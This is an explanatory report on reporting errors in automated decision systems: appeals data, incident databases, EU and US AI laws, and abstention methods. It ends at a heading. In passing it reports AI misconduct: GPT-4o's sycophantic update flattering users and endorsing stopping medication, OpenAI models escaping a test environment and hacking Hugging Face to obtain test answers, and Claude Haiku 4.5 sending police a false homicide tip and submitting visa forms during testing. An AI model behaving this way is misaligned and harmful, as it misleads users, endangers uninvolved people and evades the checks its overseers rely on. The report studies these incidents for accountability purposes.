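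Many people never learn that they have anything to report. The candidates whom Barcelona's employment agency left off its shortlists got no refusal letter, and an applicant who does get one may not know that software was involved. A reporting form should therefore ask about the outcome ("Were you refused?") and let the administrator use the reference number to identify the system. This helps applicants who get a letter, but not candidates whom nobody contacted. If those candidates are concentrated in one group, that group's reporting ratio is close to zero.

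Paying people to report would change both who takes part and what they report. Paying for every report attracts junk, while paying only for confirmed faults discourages people whose problems are real but hard to prove. A 2025 workshop abstract, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation: Mechanism Design & Modeling Considerations*, considers how to reward useful reports and how to draw statistical conclusions when reports are not independent draws from one population. It sketches a model of how users and the administrator interact, with some minimal examples. The abstract describes itself as work in progress, and administrators who expect strategic reporting do not yet have a proven design to copy.

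### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Comparing groups cannot reveal a fault that affects everyone equally, because no group is over-represented. In April 2025, users exposed such a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, without a formal reporting system.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had scored well on standard sets of test questions and passed safety tests, which concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of people and compares the results. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert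 testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were positive.

Users noticed within days. Some posted conversations on X and Reddit in which ChatGPT validated conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Others tested it deliberately. One pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and the chatbot gave some that praised hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the affair. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy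 in GPT‑4o*.

In that first statement, OpenAI attributed the fault to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Three days after the rollback had finished, it published a longer account of how this could happen. During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also saw some cases in which the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, but had no evidence of a general effect.

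Those thumb ratings are individual reports too, and OpenAI was aggregating them, but they record only whether somebody liked one answer, and people tend to like agreement. The A/B test relied on similar signals, so it had the same flaw, and collecting ten times as many ratings would not have fixed it. The posts that exposed the fault included whole conversations and the reason the user was alarmed. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to consider a trial phase for volunteers.

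Luck also played a part. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that sycophancy was unusually easy to publicise, since it affected everyone and made for funny or shocking screenshots. A fault that affects a few people over several months is less likely to go viral. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing relatives whose long conversations with ChatGPT had apparently fed delusions. Many of those cases had begun before the update, so the rollback could not have addressed them, and as of June 2025 OpenAI had published no comparable response.

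Reading public posts systematically might catch more of these slow problems. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, sorted 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT into topics that software derived from the posts. Posts about using the chatbot as a therapist or companion began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Monitoring the posts at the time could have detected the increase in October 2024, six months before the rollback. OpenAI's own usage analysis, published in 2025, found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues, but the effect on the people concerned can still be large.

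The October date comes from a method whose designers already knew what had happened. The monitor also tracks each topic's share of posts, which can rise just because other topics decline. If 50 posts in 1,000 are about companionship and 300 beginners' questions disappear, companionship's share rises from 5% to about 7% with no new posts on the topic. Beginners' questions did decline on the forum, but the rise in companionship's share came just after a new model was released, which suggests that the decline doesn't fully explain it. Reddit's users are younger, whiter, more male and more educated than the public, so the forum provides weak evidence about other groups.

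### What appeals can and cannot measure

Unlike an ordinary report, an appeal produces a second decision on the same case. Figures from American health insurance can be used to test whether the share of appeals that overturn the first decision is a reliable error rate, although they cover all refusals, whether made by a person or a program.

Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, mostly for people over 65, often require approval before a treatment. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests for approval in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. This does not mean that four in five refusals were wrong. The two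 invented insurers below would both publish these same rates.

| Per 1,000 refusals | Insurer A | Insurer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong refusals that patients appeal, all reversed | 93 | 93 |
| Correct refusals that patients appeal, all upheld | 22 | 22 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appeals | 7 | 707 |
| Appeal rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Reversal rate | 81% | 81% |

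Insurer A's patients appeal almost every wrong refusal, while insurer B's patients appeal about one in nine. This is the selective labels problem again. Even if every appeal had ended correctly, the real figures would show only that between 9% and 98% of all refusals were wrong.

Appeals are even rarer for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million refused claims for care from providers in the plans' own networks and 262,982 appeals, or about three per thousand refusals. Insurers upheld about two-thirds of the decisions that people appealed. Marketplace claims arrive after treatment and are refused, appealed and reversed for different reasons than in Medicare Advantage, so the contrast between the two is not evidence that marketplace insurers are more accurate.

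The second decision can also be wrong. A reversal may mean only that the doctor sent a missing document, as KFF notes, in which case the first decision was reasonable given the file at the time. When a refusal is upheld, the insurer has usually reviewed its own decision. Marketplace customers took only 4% of upheld refusals to an outside reviewer, and in a 2023 KFF survey only 34% of them knew they could.

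Reversal rates are also an unreliable way to compare insurers. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed Medicare Advantage refusals, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may refuse more requests that it should approve, or it may be more willing to admit mistakes. Kaiser's patients appealed only 1.6% of refusals, so its reversal rate is based on a very small and probably unusual set of cases.

To turn appeals into an error rate, an insurer has to review some of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it picks 400 at random and independent doctors find 80 of them wrong, or 20%, give or take four points. Taking the reversals at face value, the overall rate is

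0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × 0.20 ≈ 0.27

or about 27%, a long way from 81%. Most of that total comes from people who never complained.

Appeals are more useful for finding causes. If reversals of refused wheelchair requests jump from five a month to forty just after a software update, the insurer should examine the update, whatever the overall error rate. To do this, it has to record the reason for each reversal and the version of the system that made the original decision. The public data contain neither, and more than a third of the reasons insurers give for marketplace refusals are "other".

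### Bounties and flaw reports

Some organisations run bias bounties, which pay members of the public who show that a system treats a group badly. Bounties can reveal problems affecting groups that the developers never thought to test, and the finder usually has to supply evidence, which makes the report easier to check. But they reward people with time and technical skill, who may not be the people the system harms. Dai, Raji and colleagues add that bounty schemes for algorithms usually deal with each report separately, so reports with the same underlying cause may each lead to a separate small fix.

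Outside researchers who test AI models face other obstacles. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors for standard flaw reports, protection for good-faith researchers, and a way to coordinate disclosure among affected companies. Coordination matters because a trick that works on one company's chatbot may well work on its competitors' chatbots.

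*FLARE-AI* (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that people who discover flaws often do not know what to report or where, and that the organisations that receive reports rarely pass them on. The resulting open-source system, also called FLARE-AI, lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI model with one form, and is meant to send that form to every developer and registry that needs it. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release in July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it was at the demonstration stage and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

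## Incident reporting to databases and regulators

While complaints and appeals usually go to the organisation that made the decision, incident reports go to a database or regulator that covers many systems, so that one lender, for example, can learn of a fault at another. Staff can file them too, including engineers who notice a fault before customers do. What staff must report, if anything, depends on how the scheme defines an incident.

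### Which definitions include discrimination

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, take their terms from older safety-critical industries. Suppose a council's benefits software contains an outdated income limit. The limit is a hazard, meaning a flaw that can lead to harm once the software is in use. A wrongful refusal letter drafted by the software is a near miss if a clerk stops it, and a harm event if it goes out and a family loses its benefit. Wei and Heim count near misses and harm events as incidents, but not hazards.

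These terms suit a single wrongful refusal but are harder to apply to discrimination that builds up over many decisions. If a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a person reporting the gap cannot give it a date or identify any single flag as the incident.

Definitions of an AI incident vary. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of AI failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor and has published its own definition of an incident. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident", while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the companies that train the most powerful models, define a "critical safety incident".

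| Definition | What it covers | Does a gap in error rates count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and Heim | Events that harm, or nearly harm, people, property, rights or the public interest | Only if a pattern can be an event |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm events involving an AI system | Yes, once somebody alleges harm |
| OECD | An event, circumstance or series of events that leads to harm, including violations of rights | Yes, if it violates rights |
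| AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Yes, if it breaches such a law |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Four kinds of severe incident involving a frontier model | No |

Most reporting systems in older industries leave out rights violations. Wei and Heim suggest this may be because people, rather than machines, used to commit them.

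### Public catalogues

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, usually with a link to a news story, and its editors decide what to publish. The OECD's monitor uses software to find cases in the press. A hospital that plans to buy triage software, for example, can use both to look up how similar products have failed and then test for the same faults.

Incident databases miss failures that journalists don't report, and news stories seldom explain the technical cause. Wei and Heim found that these databases often lack the information engineers need to prevent a repeat, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than industry. They contrast this with an American directory of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, professional bodies and engineers.

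Incident databases are also slow to record discrimination, because someone first has to calculate the gap between groups. The journalists' analysis of Smart Check's errors came out more than a year after Amsterdam stopped the pilot. Until then, an editor would have had little to record except that the city had abandoned the model.

### Confidential reports on the aviation model

Pilots and other aviation staff in the United States can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator may not use the reports in enforcement. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other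 source had detected.

Much of the value of incident reporting comes from near misses, which are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm, or between four and five harmless incidents for every harmful one. Another estimate of the ratio is as high as 300 to one.

A similar scheme for automated decisions could collect reports from caseworkers, loan officers and data scientists. A caseworker might report that the software keeps flagging people who have just left hospital, and a developer might report that a manager ignored a failed test. Neither would have to accuse an employer publicly. But the administrator would find it harder to check a report after removing the details that identify its source. The administrator also wouldn't know how many other people had noticed the same problem but not reported it. Caseworkers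 would also miss disparities that don't show up in individual files.

The model has not transferred well so far. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already hesitate to share technical information. Labour unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. These are good reasons to doubt that AI companies would join as organisations, but they apply less to a public agency's caseworkers, who often have a union and whose employer has no competitors.

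### Mandatory reports on medical devices

American makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the agency's central database under these rules. A voluntary scheme would presumably have received far fewer reports.

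But the manufacturer also decides whether an event meets the definition, and has an interest in concluding that it does not. Car makers had a similar interest when American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over, and they denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified.

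Errors in learned software are particularly easy to leave out of incident databases. Hospital staff can usually tell when an infusion pump has broken, but if software overlooks a tumour, the only trace is a scan marked as normal. A doctor who finds the tumour a year later may assume it grew in the meantime, or blame the radiologist, and the manufacturer never hears about it.

To reproduce an error from an incident report, an investigator must know the software version, the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, and the input and output. A reporting form designed for pumps and implants might have no fields for these. If the form also omits the patient's sex and ethnicity, the regulator cannot use the reports to compare groups, even if every error is reported.

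### Why a count is not a rate

Incident reports cannot show how often a system fails unless we also know how often people use it. If two companies sell software that reads scans, the one with more reports could still have the lower failure rate, because its software may read many more scans.

| | Product A | Product B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports in a year | 30 | 10 |
| Scans read | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
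| Reports per 100,000 scans | 3 | 20 |
| Incidents that really happened | 600 | 20 |
| Incidents per 100,000 scans | 60 | 40 |

The last two rows, which regulators would not normally have, show that product A is less safe than product B. Product A's users report only one incident in 20, while product B's users report half. Without those rows, a regulator would see three times as many reports for product A, but nearly seven times as many reports per scan for product B.

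Trends in the number of reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the software is used. If reports about hiring software double in a year in which its use triples, reports per use have fallen by a third. A regulator could require companies to state the number of uses with each report. This would cost companies little because software can count uses automatically. Only a random audit would show how many incidents go unreported.

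### What the AI Act requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life, according to a written plan. Some of these data must come from deployers, since a company that sells hiring software does not see who gets hired. The plan is the natural place to commit to counting errors by group, but the article does not prescribe a specific measure, and Article 4a permits bias checks without requiring them.

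Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, in the country where they happened. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider first and then the regulator. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The latest dates run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

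- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for anything else, including most breaches of fundamental rights

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident.

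Companies complained that they could not tell what they would have to report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many of the definition's terms as undefined or vague. On 26 September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Consultation closed on 7 November. The final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, but it does not appear to have come out.

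The European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents treats misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, as Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* notes. But a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The draft's examples include discriminatory recruitment software and credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions.

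Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence with a single cause. The objection is fair where several AI systems interact. It is less convincing for ordinary discrimination, such as a credit model that excludes people from one region over thousands of decisions, because the draft accepts such a pattern as an incident. However, somebody has to find the pattern before the duty to report it begins.

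In some industries, overlapping laws limit incident reporting under the AI Act mainly to discrimination. Banks already report major computer failures under a separate EU law. According to A&O Shearman, they would therefore need to file an AI Act report only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. A similar rule applies to essential services such as energy and water.

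None of this yet binds the providers of most systems that decide about people, because the 2026 amendment in effect postponed the reporting duty, along with the other rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private lender could therefore keep using an old, unmodified scoring model without these duties ever applying to it.

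### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The American state laws have a different purpose. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, to report critical safety incidents to the state. California normally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the two laws, along with a similar one in Illinois, define such an incident identically. It must be one of the following:

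- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

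Unfair decisions about loans or benefits do not fit any of these categories, however many people they affect.

The state laws may not require a report of even a dramatic failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena argue that the laws may not have required a report, because nobody was injured and only the deception category could apply. It is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or used every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena add that the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so a report might not have settled the question.

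### Two cases

In its pilot, Amsterdam's welfare model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. SB 53 and RAISE would not require a city to report such an error, but the AI Act might once its rules apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and a model that selects welfare applicants for investigation is probably one of them. If so, a city that built its own model would have to report the error itself.

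It could dispute whether the gap amounts to a serious incident. A difference in error rates is not automatically unlawful, and the draft guidance also requires a large scale. If the model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a pilot with 800 women leads to about 18 more needless investigations than if women were flagged at the men's rate. At a national agency with 500,000 female applicants, the difference would be 11,000. The same model might therefore be reportable at the national agency but not in the pilot.

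The date a report would be due is just as uncertain. A gap of this size in one small pilot could be chance, so the city could reasonably say that it did not yet know whether it had a problem. The national agency could not say this, and its 15 days to report would start when it became aware of the gap. If it never compared men with women, the 15 days might never start. If either body had put its model into service before December 2027 and not modified it since, it might not have to comply until August 2030.

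The second case could have made somebody a murder suspect. In an automated test, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 visit randomly selected webpages, invent tasks there and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip. It claimed to recall a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its instructions had forbidden purchases, logins and "anything destructive", but not submitting forms.

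The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Two days later, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They were notified 81 days after the tip, but Anthropic didn't notice it for the first 72, so a deadline that runs from discovery would have affected only the last nine.

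None of the rules described so far would clearly have required a report:

- **Article 73** covers high-risk systems, and its rules were not yet in force. The model was also acting on an American website.
- **Article 55** of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. If Haiku 4.5 counts as such a model, the difficulty is that a tip nobody read did no serious harm.
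- **SB 53** requires injury, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer. The model deceived the police.
- **RAISE** uses the same definition and had not taken effect. If it had applied, nine days would have been too long.

The AI Act also exempts research and testing on systems that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) reports doubts about how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. It would probably not have helped Anthropic here, because the company was already selling Haiku 4.5 and had deliberately sent it to live websites.

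In Wei and Heim's terms, the tip was a near miss. If it had reached a detective and led to an innocent man's arrest, it might have become reportable in Europe, but the report would have come too late to protect him.

The disclosure prompted a new American requirement. Anthropic also told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, none of which the department processed. On 9 October a White House task force announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The requirement might cover a future false tip, but a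 biased welfare model is unlikely to be classed as a "security incident".

### Arguments against mandatory reporting

Compulsory reports take staff away from fixing the fault, and companies may have to file several about the same event. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. Arnold and Llerena propose asking companies for a short notice first and the details later, and letting them report less urgent incidents periodically. Regulators could also agree on a single form. These measures would considerably reduce the work for a large developer, but a small council that runs one model would still need somebody who knows the rules.

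Liability is a more serious problem, because it can make companies less willing to look for faults. A firm that expects its reports to be used in court may keep fewer records. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from disclosure in lawsuits. Such protection helps others learn from mistakes, but it can also deprive the people harmed of evidence. A compromise would be to protect voluntary reports of near misses, where nobody has a loss to claim for, but let courts obtain reports of harm. Wei and Heim similarly find broad agreement that organisations should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

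A low threshold can also leave regulators with too many trivial reports. If every wrong flag counted as an incident, Amsterdam's pilot alone might have generated 160 reports, at an assumed rate of 10%. A high threshold, like SB 53's, leaves out events that would have served as warnings. For automated decisions, a periodic table of errors by group would be more useful than incident reports under either threshold. It would replace those 160 reports with one and show gaps between groups that no single incident report could.

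Mandatory reporting can work when the law clearly defines what must be reported. Research by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average in American states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. Data theft is easier to define than an unfair decision, though, and Wei and Heim do not try to calculate whether reporting would be worth its cost for AI.

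The deadlines in these laws also give organisations a reason not to look for gaps, since they cannot be late in reporting one they never measured. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies would have a similar incentive to skip risk assessments if they had to report only what their assessments find. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments. For a welfare model, this would mean requiring the agency to count wrong flags by sex at fixed intervals and send the regulator the results even when it finds no gap.

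## Systems that hand over cases they are unsure about

Complaints, alarms and incident reports usually come after a wrong decision has taken effect. A system can also hold back some doubtful decisions before they take effect. The simplest design uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". If its confidence in the best answer is too low, the system makes no decision and hands the case to a person. Researchers call this abstention.

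### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when a system should hand over a case comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Suppose a wrong decision costs $10 and a human review costs $1. If the model is right with probability *p*, an automatic decision costs $10(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than $1 only when *p* is above 0.9. The system should therefore decide automatically when its confidence is at least 90% and hand over everything else. An automatic decision costs $0.50 on average at 95% confidence and $2 at 80%.

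*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general rule that the system abstains if its highest probability is no more than 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. Here a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, so the threshold is 90%. This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 5% of these cases wrong, the full cost of a review is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the threshold falls to 85%. The threshold can also differ by decision. If wrongly stopping a benefit costs 40, wrongly continuing it costs 10, and reviewers are always right, the system must be more than 97.5% confident to stop a payment but only more than 90% confident to continue one.

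The rule depends on calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a benefits model makes 1,000 decisions, each with a stated 95% chance of being correct, but only 80% are correct. If each error costs 10 and each review costs 1, the office expects the errors to cost 500, but they cost 2,000. Reviewing all the decisions would have cost 1,000. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice.

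The office can use old cases with known answers to correct the model's confidence scores, so that a stated 95% becomes 80% and the system hands those cases over. But *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains that such a correction leaves the cases in the same order of confidence. If the model often gives its mistakes higher scores than its correct answers, no threshold will separate them.

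A model can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for one group. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to 500 decisions about group A and 100 about group B, and gets 470 and 70 of them right. Overall, 540 of the 600 decisions are correct, which matches the 90% confidence, but in group B only 70% are. If an error costs 10 times as much as a review, each automatic decision in group B costs three times as much as a review on average. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Unequal Uncertainty* that developers rarely check calibration for the whole population, let alone within groups.

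### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers, which grows when the model is less certain. It guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. For example, a benefits office that uses a model to sort applications into "pay", "ask for documents" and "refuse" could choose 80%.

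1. The office takes nine past applications with known answers that it did not use to train the model.
2. For each one, it subtracts the model's probability for the right answer from 1, so a high score means the model did badly. In order, the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80.
3. It multiplies the number of cases plus one by the target, rounding up if necessary. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth score, 0.55, becomes the cut-off.
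4. For a new application, the model gives "pay" 50%, "ask for documents" 46% and "refuse" 4%. Their scores are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.96. The office keeps the answers that score no more than 0.55, which are "pay" and "ask for documents".
5. Because two answers remain, the application goes to a caseworker. If only one had remained, the system could have acted on it.

The set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 80% if the new application and the nine old ones are independent draws from the same population. This probability is an average over all applications and all the old cases the office might have drawn.

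A system whose sets of possible answers include the right one in 80% of cases can still get more than 20% of its automatic decisions wrong. Suppose it decides automatically when a set contains a single answer. If 500 of 1,000 sets contain a single answer, which is right in 350 cases, and the other 500 are longer and include the right answer in 450, coverage is 80% but 30% of the automatic decisions are wrong. Average coverage can also be 80% when coverage for one group is much lower. If group A has 900 applicants and group B has 100, coverage of 83% in A and 53% in B averages 80%.

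An office can guarantee coverage for each group by calculating a separate cut-off for it, if it knows who belongs to which group. With a 95% target, this takes at least 19 old cases per group. With fewer, the method has to keep every possible answer, so every application from that group goes to a caseworker. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

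Equal coverage may also not produce equal results once people use the sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 600 online participants one of three tasks, such as guessing someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second. Ordinary sets raised the odds of a correct guess by 34% for younger people in the photographs and by 8% for older ones. Sets with equalised coverage raised the odds by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older ones, because the method had added extra answers to the sets for the harder group. The fall for older people was not statistically significant, but the difference between groups widened in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the size of the sets instead. That may suit a person who wants a short list of suggestions, but it is riskier if the system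 acts on single answers, because the harder group would get more wrong answers.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule ignores how good the reviewer is at a particular kind of case. Learning to defer also uses the reviewer's past decisions, so the system can estimate when the reviewer is likely to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a method for training such systems.

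Suppose the model is 85% accurate on applications with foreign income, and caseworkers, who seldom see them, are 60% accurate. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 90%, the system hands these applications over. But if each error costs 10 and each review costs 1, an automatic decision costs 1.5 on average, while handing an application over costs 5 (1 for the review and 4 for the caseworkers' errors). A system that has learned to defer would therefore decide these applications itself. If caseworkers were 99% accurate, handing an application over would cost 1.1 on average, and the system would do so.

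Training a system to hand over cases requires examples for which the office knows both the caseworker's decision and the right answer. It also assumes that caseworkers stay as accurate as they were in the training data. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that fatigue and cognitive biases change people's accuracy over time. Their system also uses a record of the expert's recent successes and failures, and it outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. An office that learns the right answer only months later could not keep such a record up to date.

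### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while making a system less accurate for one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) demonstrated this on five public datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, chosen because models tend to learn a misleading cue from them. In the X-rays, for example, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Many patients with fluid already had a chest tube, so a model could do well by looking for tubes. It would then miss fluid in patients without a tube, whose condition a doctor might not yet have found.

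Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy on the cases the model still decided as they raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on every dataset. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, handing over half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a test of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model handed over more cases. Results for the worst-served group were mixed on the other three datasets.

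The cause is mistakes the system makes with high confidence. In the following invented example, the system hands over its least confident decisions, which are right half the time in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All decisions | 90 right, 10 wrong | 45 right, 55 wrong |
| Handed over | 5 right, 5 wrong | 15 right, 15 wrong |
| Still automatic | 85 right, 5 wrong | 30 right, 40 wrong |
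| Accuracy | rises from 90% to 94% | falls from 45% to 43% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstention raises accuracy when accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it when accuracy starts below 50%. Accuracy below 50% is unusual for a whole population but quite possible in a small group.

They addressed this by training the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performed worst. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, at similar rates. The method needs group labels during training. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, instead adjust a model that has already been trained. They use unlabelled cases to control how often it abstains and how its predictions are distributed across groups.

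Later tests suggest that ordinary abstention does not reliably harm or help. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark, found that abstaining reduced errors but did not balance predictions between groups. On US income data, methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures. But in a study of software that predicts pupils' answers, *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. They rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. (Equal abstention rates do not guarantee equal accuracy on the remaining cases.)

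Handing over cases can also disadvantage some groups. If a lender's model is less certain about applicants from a minority because it was trained on fewer of their credit histories, more of them have to wait for a manual review. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, unless the lender can justify it. They prefer to show staff the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag, so that everybody goes through the same process. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether this leads to better decisions.

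### Do people correct the cases they receive?

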